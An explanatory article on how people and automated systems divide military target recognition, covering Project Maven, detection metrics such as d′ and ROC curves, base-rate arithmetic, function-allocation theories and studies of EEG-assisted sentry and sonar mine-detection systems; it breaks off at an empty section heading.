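# Shared Perception: How People and Automated Systems Divide Target Recognition

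## What is divided, and how recognition errors are measured

In shared perception, a person and an automated system examine the same scene and divide the work of recognising what is in it. In a typical case, software processes drone video first and draws a labelled box around each object it classifies as a vehicle. An imagery analyst then rejects a box that encloses a shed, works out what the trucks in the other boxes are doing on the road, and decides whether to report it.

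The US military has organised part of its imagery work this way since 2017, when it launched Project Maven to apply deep learning to drone video because there was more of it than analysts could review. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, recounts how Maven's analysts moved from scanning everything to supervising what the software found. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), where Pierson was director for analysis, took over the imagery side of Maven in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists several uses for the technology, including pointing analysts toward unusual activity almost as it happens. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, told a conference that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour (Breaking Defense, 2025). A single team taking them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each target.

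Most of the relevant research goes by other names. Army engineers write about aided target recognition, and radiologists write about computer-aided detection or diagnosis. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) already treated the two as one problem, since soldiers and radiologists both receive more images than they can read. Defence policy writers prefer "human-machine teaming", which the Atlantic Council (2023) applies to any use of AI or autonomous systems alongside human decision-makers, including drone swarms. Shared perception is narrower and covers only recognition. Researchers disagree about how to divide recognition between people and machines, and about whether the division should be fixed. Comparing their answers requires a list of the tasks to be divided and a way to count mistakes.

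### The steps of recognition

Recognising a target takes several steps, and a system that is good at one may be poor at the next. The first step is search, which means covering the area and choosing where to look. The second is detection, which means telling an object apart from the background and sensor noise. The Army then uses three grades of naming. Ratches and colleagues define classification as telling whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels, recognition as telling whether a tracked vehicle is a tank, a personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun, and identification as giving its exact type. (Writers outside this tradition usually call the first two grades classification and keep "recognition" for the whole process.) Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, adds a finer grade, "fingerprinting", which means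 establishing that a particular car is the one used to plant the bomb.

Each grade requires a more detailed picture. Around 1958, John Johnson worked out how much detail a human observer needs. He measured it in line pairs, each made up of one dark and one light bar that the observer can just tell apart. One line pair across the object's smallest dimension was enough for detection, while recognition took four and identification eight. A picture good enough to detect a vehicle may therefore lack the detail any observer would need to identify it.

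How precisely a target must be named depends on the purpose. Pierson notes that "tank" or "truck" will do for much analysis, but a targeting decision may depend on whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90, with legal consequences and a risk of escalation if the answer is wrong. Definitions also vary between programmes. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, cites a programme that counted a person on foot as "identified" once the system had established that the person was carrying a large weapon rather than a length of timber or a farm tool. The military later revised its own definitions in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* to cover human targets and urban operations. A claim that a system "identifies" targets therefore means little without the definition its makers used.

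Judgment in context is the step after naming. Context here means knowledge of place, time, surroundings and purpose that changes how likely an identification is to be right, or what follows if it is. The textbook chapter gives the example of a military vehicle that stands outside an armoury as decoration. Software that labels it a tank has detected and identified it correctly, but nobody should treat it as a threat. Intent is even harder to judge. Ratches observes that detecting a person may once have been enough, but soldiers now have to determine whether that person is hostile. The last step is the decision to act, which also involves rules of engagement and the risk to bystanders, and can go wrong even when every earlier step went right.

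The steps do not always run in this order. *Toward a Methodology for Man-Machine Function Allocation* (Wylie, Dick and Mackie, 1975) divides military surveillance into thirteen functions, from memory to learning, and divides classification alone into eleven tasks. In two of those tasks, the operator or the computer has already guessed the type of target and searches the data again for faint signals that such a target should give off. Anyone who assigns search to the machine and classification to the person has to decide who does these later searches.

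### What the software takes in and reports

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies objects of interest in sensor data. In aided target recognition (AiTR), the software passes its findings to a person, who makes the final decision. The two differ more in how the software is used than in the code, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that most ATR systems are really AiTR when viewed as part of the wider system. A missile that picks out its own target after launch is ATR in the strict sense, because no person needs to see the image.

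The typical input is a two-dimensional image with the sensor's position, its altitude and the time, and sometimes a terrain map or a laser measurement of distance. Distance is important because it determines how large a tank should appear. In the traditional design, a prescreener picks out anything that stands out from its surroundings. A classifier then rejects the clutter (things that resemble targets but aren't, such as a warm patch of ground or a gap between two trees) and labels what remains. A modern neural network may do both jobs in a single pass. Both designs produce a report that gives each object's location in the image and on the map, one or more class labels, and a confidence score. On the analyst's screen, the report appears as a cue, which is a box, mark or label that draws the eye to a possible target.

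A person and a machine viewing the same scene often receive different data. In one example from the textbook chapter, the ATR receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the human viewer gets 30 frames a second at 8 bits, with overlays on top. A faint object may be clear in the ATR's data but invisible in the viewer's, so the software is not necessarily wrong when an analyst sees nothing inside a box it drew.

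The software scores every candidate object and gives a cue only for those that score above a set threshold. Ratches describes how Army evaluators choose this threshold. They train the algorithm on one set of images, decide from the operational requirement how many false alarms users can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then run the algorithm on new images. Each false alarm takes up an operator's time, and a crew that fires at one gives away its position.

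In the field, the threshold produces the expected rates only to the extent that new images resemble the old ones, so a change of season or background can alter those rates. A confidence score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that nine in ten such objects are targets unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes under similar conditions. Pierson finds that US intelligence agencies have little doctrine on what an analyst should do with such a score.

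### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have a standard way of describing how people and machines divide work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10 it decides and acts without consulting anyone. The idea spread well beyond undersea vehicles. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, observe that many approaches to human-machine cooperation use levels of autonomy both to rate the machine and to decide which tasks to give it.

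A single level of automation describes a recognition system poorly, because the same system may search without help but never fire a weapon. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The drone analyst's software would rate high on the first two stages and low on the last two, while a missile seeker rates high on all four.

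Shared perception doesn't fit neatly into the model's second stage, analysis. The model treats analysis as a single stage, but people and machines usually divide it. The machine labels an object as a truck, and the person notices that the truck makes no sense where it is. Parasuraman and colleagues nevertheless meant their model to help designers choose what to automate and how far. The older Fitts list, a tally of what people and machines each do better, served the same purpose.

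### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Any observer who must call an object target or non-target can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A target that the observer reports is a hit, and one that goes unreported is a miss. A non-target that the observer reports is a false alarm, and the remaining outcome is a correct rejection. Two proportions summarise all four:

- hit rate, H = hits ÷ all targets
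- false-alarm rate, F = false alarms ÷ all non-targets

Neither measure is very useful alone. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that software can achieve a perfect hit rate by declaring a detection at every pixel.

Signal detection theory, which grew up around radar and which psychologists then took over for human observers, separates two things that these rates mix together. Suppose that each object gives the observer some quantity of evidence. Targets give more on average than non-targets, but the two distributions overlap, so that some sheds look more like trucks than some trucks do. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence that the observer requires before reporting a target. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, then

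d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A nervous sentry and a relaxed one may have the same eyesight, hence the same d′, and differ only in criterion. For software the criterion is simply the threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. To draw it for an ATR, an evaluator ranks all the reports by confidence and goes through them from most to least confident. Each real target moves the line up a step, and each false alarm moves it a step to the right. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no reports pass, and ends at the top right, where all of them do. Software that cannot tell targets from clutter produces a straight diagonal line, and better software produces a curve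 that bows further toward the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but only a better sensor, a better algorithm or an easier scene raises the curve.

The term "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. Psychologists use it for F, the proportion of non-targets reported as targets. Military evaluators more often use it for the number of false alarms per square kilometre, per frame or per square degree of view, because nobody can say how many non-targets there are in open country. But in video, a single rock may set off thirty false alarms a second. Verifying a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre would also require knowing which targets were present across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, and that ground truth depends partly on the opinions of the analysts who labelled the test images.

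The two traditions can be joined, at least in one setting. In *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, Turner (1995) showed twelve people infrared video from low-level flights against ground targets. This was a harder test than the still pictures with one target or none used in most earlier laboratory work. He scored the participants with a version of d′ and with the military's curve, which plots hits against the number of false alarms. The two scores increased together almost linearly, so evaluators could in principle score pilots and ATR devices on the same scale.

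### Ten thousand patches

The base rate is the share of examined items that are targets, and it affects an analyst's work more than either of the rates above. Suppose an aerial survey yields 10,000 image patches, 20 of which hold a target, and the software has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. The formula gives a d′ of about 3.3, which is strong. The software marks 18 of the 20 targets and about 200 of the 9,980 empty patches. The analyst therefore receives about 218 cues, of which about 8 per cent are correct.

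The same result follows from the odds. Before the software runs, the odds that a given patch holds a target are 1 to 499. A cue is 45 times as likely on a target as on an empty patch (0.90 ÷ 0.02), so it raises the odds to 45 to 499. That is roughly 1 to 11, so the cue is still probably wrong despite the large increase.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 patches contained targets, 92 per cent of the same software's cues would be correct at the same threshold. On a test set made up half of targets and half of clutter, the figure would be 98 per cent, which is one reason a system can perform well in a demonstration and later frustrate its users. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never marked anything would be correct on 99.8 per cent of the survey's patches, compared with 98 per cent for the software.

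Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If d′ stays the same and the bell-curve assumption holds, the survey comes out as follows:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Targets missed, of 20 | False cues | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.002 | 0.68 | 6 or 7 | 20 | 40% |
| As above | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| Loose | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 or 1 | 1,000 | 2% |

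The best row depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false cue, which the software cannot determine. At the Army's hoped-for pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, checking the 218 cues in the middle row would take about 13 minutes, while checking all 10,000 patches would take ten hours.

The analyst saves work by not opening 9,782 patches. Two of these, about one in 4,900, contain targets, and an analyst who looks only where the software has put a box will miss both.

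## The view that the machine should search and the person should judge context

The simplest rule for dividing recognition is to give each part of the work to whichever does it better, the person or the software. Under this rule today, software searches all 10,000 patches, because it doesn't tire, and a person decides whether the few hundred things it marks make sense where they are. This works only if the software misses so few targets that nobody needs to repeat its search, and if the person adds something the software lacks, quickly enough to keep up.

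### Lists of abilities

A committee of the US National Research Council drew up the Fitts list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, in 1951 while preparing for a national air traffic control system. In the version that Cummings (2014) reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, machines are faster, more consistent, better at literal recall and able to handle more channels at once, while people are better at inductive reasoning, correcting errors and coping with variation in what they perceive.

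The argument for machine search comes from the same list's entry on consistency, even though the list rates machines as good at measuring quantities and poor at recognising patterns. Taken literally, the rating on patterns would rule machines out of image search, which is largely a matter of telling a truck from a shed. On consistency, Cummings notes that people struggle to hold their attention for more than 20 or 30 minutes, and an analyst would need at least twenty such stretches to check every patch in the survey.

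Critics who favour joint design object that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. Cummings still compares their strengths but sorts the work by the kind of reasoning it requires. She starts with three kinds that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished. Skill-based behaviour is practised, nearly automatic correction of errors, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour means choosing and following the right stored procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from a mental model when no procedure fits. Cummings adds expertise, the judgment people acquire by handling many unusual cases.

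Uncertainty grows as tasks move from skill to expertise, and so does the case for giving them to a person. Cummings would automate skills where the sensors are reliable, and rules where engineers have tested the rule set well. For tasks that need knowledge, she would have the machine organise and filter the data, and for those that need expertise, assist the person. One of her examples is the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain judged that he couldn't reach an airport, while the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best glide speed. In an imagery cell, the software would search every frame equally thoroughly, and the analyst would work out that a line of trucks stopped in a field is there for the harvest.

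The condition about sensors matters a great deal for images. In 2014 Cummings thought that computer vision mostly did not meet it, and she cited a celebrated program that had learned from unlabelled pictures and recognised objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy. That assessment is out of date. Her framework still makes sense, but applying it today means giving the machine a task that she would not have given it in 2014.

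### Ratings from 1975

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had helped pay for a much more detailed attempt four decades earlier. Wylie and colleagues split surveillance into functions and tasks, then rated each task from 1 to 9 for how much it needed an operator. Tasks rated 1 to 3 were ones a machine clearly ought to do. Those rated 7 to 9 almost certainly needed a person, because attempts to automate them had run into extreme difficulty or the researchers foresaw trouble. The researchers had misgivings about giving each task a single number and hoped that people would argue with the results.

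| Task | Rating in 1975 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Beam forming (combining an array of sensors to give resolution in space) | 1 | Still a machine task |
| Converting coordinates | 1 | Still a machine task |
| Fixing a target's position | 2 | Still a machine task |
| Estimating how likely each class of target is to produce the signal | 3 | Still a machine task |
| Making the classification decision | 3 | Software proposes a label, and in aided systems a person decides |
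| Working out what a target has been doing | 7 | Still largely the analyst's job |
| Detecting brief signals | 8 | Software does this in many settings |
| Associating features with the right target | 8 | Software does this in images |

The two 8s are the ratings that technology has at least partly overturned. Wylie and colleagues knew of no automatic system that could adequately associate features with targets when many targets were present at once. They blamed this partly on designers, who tended to leave out the features that were hardest to extract. Modern networks learn features from labelled examples, so nobody has to specify them, and drawing a labelled box around each of thirty trucks in a video frame is now routine. The change is harder to judge for brief signals. A phone can detect a spoken wake word in a kitchen, but detecting brief sounds in the ocean is harder, and much of the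 1975 report concerns sonar.

Together, the ratings nearly reverse the division people recommend today. Wylie and colleagues wanted operators to do the perceiving, because they considered people generally better at picking out features. They wanted computers to do much of the reasoning that followed, up to the classification decision, because people are unreliable at logic and at remembering large amounts of data. Software has since taken over much of the perceiving, while people still make the final decision, often for legal and military reasons that have little to do with who is better at it. A division based on comparative ability therefore needs revising whenever those abilities change.

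The 7 has held up better. Wylie and colleagues wrote that expert operators constantly infer what a target has been doing from its history, and use that to identify it. This is close to what the modern version of the view means by context, although machines can now use some context too.

### What people see in a glance

The person can keep up with the software only if judging a picture takes very little time. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked people to respond only when a picture contained an animal. Participants averaged 94 per cent correct, according to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*, a later study of the same ability. Brain recordings for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which gives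 an estimate of how long the brain took to sort them.

Those photographs appeared one at a time, each followed by a blank screen. An analyst working through a stream of pictures has a harder task, because each new picture interferes with the processing of the last. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (*Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, 2013) tested this with rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which pictures follow one another in the same place without a gap. They showed sequences of six or twelve pictures at 13 to 80 milliseconds each, and named a target such as "smiling couple" just before or just after the sequence.

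In *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection*, people viewed six-picture sequences and learned the target's name only afterwards. Their accuracy was well below Thorpe's 94 per cent. They detected about 60 per cent of targets at 13 milliseconds a picture and 73 per cent at 80, and they reported a target in a quarter of the sequences that had none. Maguire and Howe (2016) dispute the lower limit in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*. Working systems allow 100 or 200 milliseconds a picture, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

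A more serious question for this view is what people recognize so quickly, because the view relies on scene gist, the general meaning of a scene. Thorpe's participants were looking for an object. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues had people choose between pictures by moving their eyes, and concluded in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) that people detect an animal before they know what kind of scene it is in. This counts against one theory, that Thorpe's participants got the answer from the overall look of the scene. Fast object detection therefore does not prove that people grasp a situation equally fast.

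Better evidence for gist comes from medicine. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists briefly saw mammograms, some with subtle abnormalities. Their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and about 1 after two seconds. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 0.7 means catching 64 per cent of the abnormal cases and wrongly flagging 36 per cent of the normal ones. That is far too weak for a diagnosis, but impressive for a quarter-second look. Novices did no better than chance. Recognising an animal in a photograph draws on a lifetime of looking at animals, and analysts of sonar or overhead imagery need training to gain equivalent experience.

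Some of what the radiologists pick up may have no particular location. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been reported as normal but came from women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists could tell these from the mammograms of healthy women better than chance, even when the images contained no visible sign of cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* attributes this kind of signal to the texture of the whole breast. Its full title also describes the evidence as complementary to what machines capture through detailed inspection, so a glance may add information that careful reading misses. This is probably the best support for having a person's quick impression alongside a machine's list of locations.

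People are poor at locating things exactly from a glance. After 500 milliseconds, Evans's radiologists could tell that a mammogram was abnormal, but when they tried to mark the spot on a blank outline they did no better than chance. However, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that 250 milliseconds was enough for breast-screening radiologists to detect and locate a mass, and that nodules in X-rays drew radiologists' attention after only 200. Detection was still modest, with radiologists finding 64 per cent of the nodules and untrained people 49 per cent. People also can't count more than about four objects exactly at a glance, and they easily overlook small ones, especially away from the centre of their gaze. The division of labour suits these limits because software is good at reporting positions and counts.

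### Two filters in a row

When a person checks only what the software has marked, a target has to pass both of them to count. If their errors are unrelated, the rates multiply:

- hit rate of the pair = software's hit rate × person's hit rate on the marked items
- false-alarm rate of the pair = software's false-alarm rate × person's false-alarm rate on the marked items

Suppose the person in the 10,000-patch survey accepts 95 per cent of the cues that mark real targets and rejects 90 per cent of the false cues. Together, the person and the software then find 17 of the 20 targets, with about 20 false alarms. The software alone, with its threshold set strictly enough to give only 20 false alarms, would find only 13 or 14.

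The gain depends on how good the person's second look is. A person with a d′ of 1, like a radiologist after two seconds, could keep 95 per cent of the targets only by also accepting 74 per cent of the false cues. That would leave about 148 false alarms. The software could have reached the same number with slightly fewer misses by tightening its own threshold, so in this example a weak human check is worse than none. The software can help the person judge well by showing one small, centred candidate at a time.

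Several research groups have built systems on this plan. Software cuts a large image into small pieces, called chips, and a person watches them flash up in the centre of a screen at five or ten a second. The person could mark each interesting chip by pressing a key. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* puts the fastest reliable hand responses in such tasks at about 260 milliseconds. At ten chips a second, two more have appeared by then, and slower presses are hard to match to the right chip.

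Many of the systems therefore measure brain activity. The person wears a cap of electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), and a program looks for the P300, a change in electrical activity that follows something the viewer finds significant. The P300 shows roughly when something caught the person's attention, but not what they saw. The computer uses this timing to give each chip an interest score, and the highest-scoring chips get a closer look. The software can also make the viewing easier. Hild, Pavel and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing target detection using a hybrid human-computer system*, used computer vision to bring likely targets closer to the centre of the chip, where people should detect them more easily.

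### The DARPA sentry system

DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, begun in 2008, applied this plan to sentry duty. A tripod held a 120-megapixel camera with a 120-degree field of view. Software picked out possible threats, and an operator in an EEG cap viewed them at about ten images a second. *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (DARPA, 2012) reports that the camera and software alone gave 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the operator cut this to five, out of 2,304 target events an hour, and the full system recognised 91 per cent of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100 per cent.

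MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reported the same improvement as a fall in false alarms from 35 per cent to 0.2 per cent. These percentages are the hourly figures divided by 2,304. If each event filled one image, the operator could view an hour's events in under four minutes.

Those numbers are impressive, but DARPA did not give the software's hit rate before the operator stepped in, so readers can't tell from the 91 per cent figure how many real targets the operator rejected along with the 805 false alarms. The comparison with unaided soldiers is also imprecise, because DARPA put the miss rate with existing equipment at 47 per cent or more, while MIT Technology Review had people detecting 47 per cent. The magazine also said that a participant in the test reviewed recorded footage, which is easier than standing watch. HRL Laboratories'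 *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* says that an earlier version outperformed expert observers with binoculars in desert and tropical field tests, but HRL developed the system. Devi Parikh, a computer vision researcher whom the magazine interviewed, warned that P300 signals may vary enough between people to require training or tuning for each user.

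### Mines in San Diego Bay

A smaller study at the University of California, San Diego, gave more detailed results. Barngrover (2013), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, used 450 sonar images of the floor of San Diego Bay, containing 150 views of 17 inert mines. The software was a seven-stage classifier trained on 975 other images. In training, each stage had to keep 99.5 per cent of the mines and no more than half of the image windows without mines. If every stage just met those goals, the classifier would keep 97 per cent of the mines and fewer than 1 per cent of the other windows.

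On the test images, the classifier alone found 98 per cent of the mines at its loosest setting, with 146 false alarms per square kilometre. At the middle setting it found 96 per cent with 28 false alarms per square kilometre, and at the strictest it found 90 per cent with 11.

Six volunteers tried the task without the classifier's help. Barngrover cut each sonar image into sixteen chips and showed them at five a second, after calibrating the EEG program for each person. All six did poorly. A typical mine and its shadow filled about 1 per cent of each chip, and the volunteers had no time to search the rest. When the classifier chose the chips, it also cropped them so that the mine filled about 16 per cent of the picture, and the volunteers did much better.

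It is less clear whether people improved on the classifier. At the loosest setting, the classifier alone was more accurate overall than any of the 13 people who took part, although many of them removed false alarms while keeping most of the mines. At the middle setting, one of six people beat it. At the strictest setting, two of five beat it by a wide margin, but the five averaged about the same as the classifier. The strict classifier had also discarded 16 of the 150 views before anyone saw them, so no viewer could recover those.

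Viewers stay alert when about 4 per cent of the chips contain a target, but the strict classifier's output had a much higher share, with 134 mines in 415 chips. Barngrover therefore mixed in 2,985 chips known to be empty. At five chips a second, viewing the whole set takes more than eleven minutes, not counting breaks. In that time an operator could have spent 1.6 seconds on each of the 415 real candidates. The study did not test whether ordinary looking at that pace would have done better.

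The best results came from a third stage, in which Barngrover trained a second classifier on both the software's image measurements and the interest scores of five or six people. On held-out images, it outperformed both the first classifier and the best single viewer. That gain may have come partly from pooling several people's scores. It also came from combining human and machine evidence, which differs from dividing the job between them.

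In UC San Diego's *Combining computer vision and brain computer interface for faster mine detection* (2015), Ryan Kastner, one of the researchers, explained the pairing by saying that computers find subtle mathematical patterns while people see the big picture. But each chip showed the volunteers only the classifier's window plus a margin of about ten pixels, with nothing to indicate where on the seabed it lay or what was nearby. They were judging whether a shape looked like a mine, which the classifier had just done by other means. The San Diego results therefore support a fast human check on a machine's detections more than they support leaving context to people. The DARPA operator may have had more context, and HRL says that using the operator's brain makes threat detection context-specific, but the published false-alarm figures don't distinguish the effect of knowing the situation from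 that of being able to recognise a bird.

### What the operator's effort buys

A fair comparison of ways to divide the work has to count the operator's time as well as the targets found. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) did this in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, at NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy. Using data from a real mine-search exercise at sea and people acting as operators, they measured recognition performance against operator effort for several divisions of labour between people and computers. They argue that navies that still do the job by hand could make significant gains by adopting their strategies immediately, at little cost or risk.

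The 10,000-patch survey shows why effort is a useful measure. If the analyst recognises every target in the patches they open, they would find, on average, less than half a target in 218 patches chosen at random, but 18 in the 218 that the software marks, or one for every 12 patches. Loosening the threshold to the lowest row of the earlier table would add about 800 patches and one or two more targets, or roughly one for every 500 patches. Nearly 9,000 patches would then remain, with about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them contains a target.

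## The view that responsibilities should match abilities and the work be designed jointly

The calculations for the 10,000-patch survey assume that the analyst's skill is fixed, so that someone who checks 218 cues judges each patch as well as someone who has searched the whole area. Critics of ability lists reject that assumption, arguing that handing one step to a machine changes the steps left to the person, so designers cannot find a good division of work by scoring the two separately. They think designers should plan both jobs together and give the machine only as much responsibility as its performance justifies.

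### Complementary or comparable

The objection is almost as old as the lists. Nehemiah Jordan made it in 1963, in an article quoted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that engineers can only make it by describing both in the same terms, which in practice are terms that suit machines. Once they have described a human function that way, someone can in principle build a device that performs it better, so the comparison always ends in replacing the person. Jordan thought the two were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible, and that a good system uses each to make up for what the other lacks.

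Part of this argument is out of date. In Jordan's day, a machine could generally take over a task only after someone had specified it exactly, so people kept the tasks they couldn't describe. Networks that learn from labelled examples have removed that limit for much of image recognition. The argument for designing the two jobs together still holds, because it doesn't depend on which tasks people can describe.

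*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, adds that the comparison shaped how engineers treated people. It says that, from the beginning, human engineering used training, design and automation to make people as reliable as the machines beside them.

Dekker and Woods (2002) went further, arguing that asking "who does what" cannot improve coordination, because automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person in one step without changing the rest of the work. De Winter and Dodou quote a later book by Dekker, in which he argues that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

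This could happen to the drone analyst. An analyst who watches every frame of a road for weeks learns, perhaps without trying, what normal traffic looks like. If software takes over the search, the analyst loses those weeks of watching and has to decide whether a line of trucks is unusual after seeing mostly the moments when the software drew a box. A list that assigns search to the machine and context to the person leaves out the fact that the analyst got the context by searching. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask a different question: "How do we make them get along together?"

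### Why sonar operators switched the alarm off

Allen and Kessel (2002) examined why experienced sonar operators switched off the automatic detection available to them. They focused on how much responsibility the alarm was given. A more obvious explanation is that too many alarms were false, and experimenters have studied how false alarms affect trust.

If an operator has to examine all the sonar data anyway and can overrule every alert, the automated alarm is wholly subordinate. Most of its alerts either repeat what the operator has already noticed or point to something the operator will reject. It helps only when it catches something the operator overlooked, which an experienced operator expects to be rare. Since every alert also takes a moment's attention, it is reasonable to switch the alarm off. Giving the alarm too much responsibility is worse, because nobody checks the data it doesn't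 flag, and one missed mine can end the mission. Under Allen and Kessel's balance principle, the machine's responsibility should lie between these extremes, at a level that matches its ability.

Either explanation could account for operators switching their detectors off. If false alarms were the only problem, operators would leave a more accurate detector on. If the problem was responsibility, they might switch off even a fairly accurate one as long as they still had to examine everything themselves.

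Allen and Kessel proposed three kinds of remedy: advisory, advanced sensor and ergonomic. For example, a detector in an advisory role could offer a second opinion when an operator is unsure about a faint echo. As an advanced sensor, it could remove stretches of seabed where it finds nothing, and the operator would treat what remained as the sensor's picture. An ergonomic aid could sound an occasional alarm to keep the operator alert through a long, mostly empty watch.

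The filter and the wake-up alarm need opposite settings, and a mediocre detector can do either job. The software in the 10,000-patch survey had a d′ of about 3.3. A much weaker detector, with a d′ of 2, would give these results on the same patches if the bell-curve assumption holds:

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Patches marked | Targets among them, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high hit rate | 0.99 | 0.63 | about 6,300 | 19 or 20 |
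| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 1,600 | 17 |
| Very low false-alarm rate | 0.14 | 0.001 | about 13 | 3 |

At the first setting, the detector marks nearly two-thirds of the empty patches, so it looks very poor when tested alone. As a first filter, it still removes about 3,700 patches. At 1,000 patches an hour, that saves the analyst 3.7 hours out of ten, with about a one-in-five chance of losing at least one target. The detector has real responsibility here, because nobody will open those 3,700 patches. Its modest ability is enough because it only has to be right about the patches that look emptiest.

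The last setting misses 17 of the 20 targets, so it would be a very bad filter. It gives an operator who is already looking at everything about 13 cues in ten hours. Ten of them are false because targets are so rare, but checking all 13 takes less than a minute in total. Cummings puts the limit of sustained attention at 20 or 30 minutes, so one cue every 45 minutes may not be enough to keep an operator alert, and a designer might loosen the threshold a little.

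An engineer who tested the detector by itself might well choose the balanced setting, where it has the same error rate on targets and on empty patches. At that setting, the detector loses three targets when used as a filter and interrupts about 1,600 times when used to keep an operator alert. The right threshold depends on what the operator will do with the output, which a test of the detector alone doesn't cover.

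### Observing, predicting and directing

Setting the machine's responsibility doesn't ensure that people can work with it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, wrote that designers need to build in from the beginning ways for users to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need to step in.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a design method. They treat predictability as a separate requirement, which gives three:

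- Observability means that each side can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability means that each side's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each side can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

In an imagery cell, the software might be observable if the analyst could see which areas it couldn't examine because of cloud. It would be predictable if the analyst knew that it tends to miss vehicles under trees. It would be directable if the analyst could lower the threshold over one village, or tell it that a certain box encloses a shed and have it stop marking the shed. Most of these features don't raise the software's own hit rate, so a designer trying only to raise that rate would have little reason to build them.

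The method starts from interdependence, the relationships people and machines use to manage what they need from each other. Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, where one side can't do the job without the other, from soft ones, where it could manage alone but would do better with help. For example, a colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is responding to a soft dependency. In the researchers' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

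To find these relationships, the designer makes an interdependence analysis table, which breaks the task into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and other capacities each requires. For each subtask, the designer names someone who could perform it and others who could support them, then repeats this with the roles changed. The designer rates each performer and supporter by colour. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask alone, yellow means less than fully reliable, orange means able to contribute but not to finish, and red means unable. For a supporter, green means their help could save effort, yellow means it could improve reliability, orange means the performer must have it, and red means they cannot help.

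One of their worked examples, a small case of shared perception, is a robot described in a 2001 thesis by T. W. Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through one. When it couldn't tell, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The table rates the robot as unreliable at interpreting obstacles and the person as able to improve its reliability. These ratings lead to three requirements: the person has to be able to see the obstacle, the answer has to change what the robot does, and the robot has to ask before it drives on.

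### The hose in the Virtual Robotics Challenge

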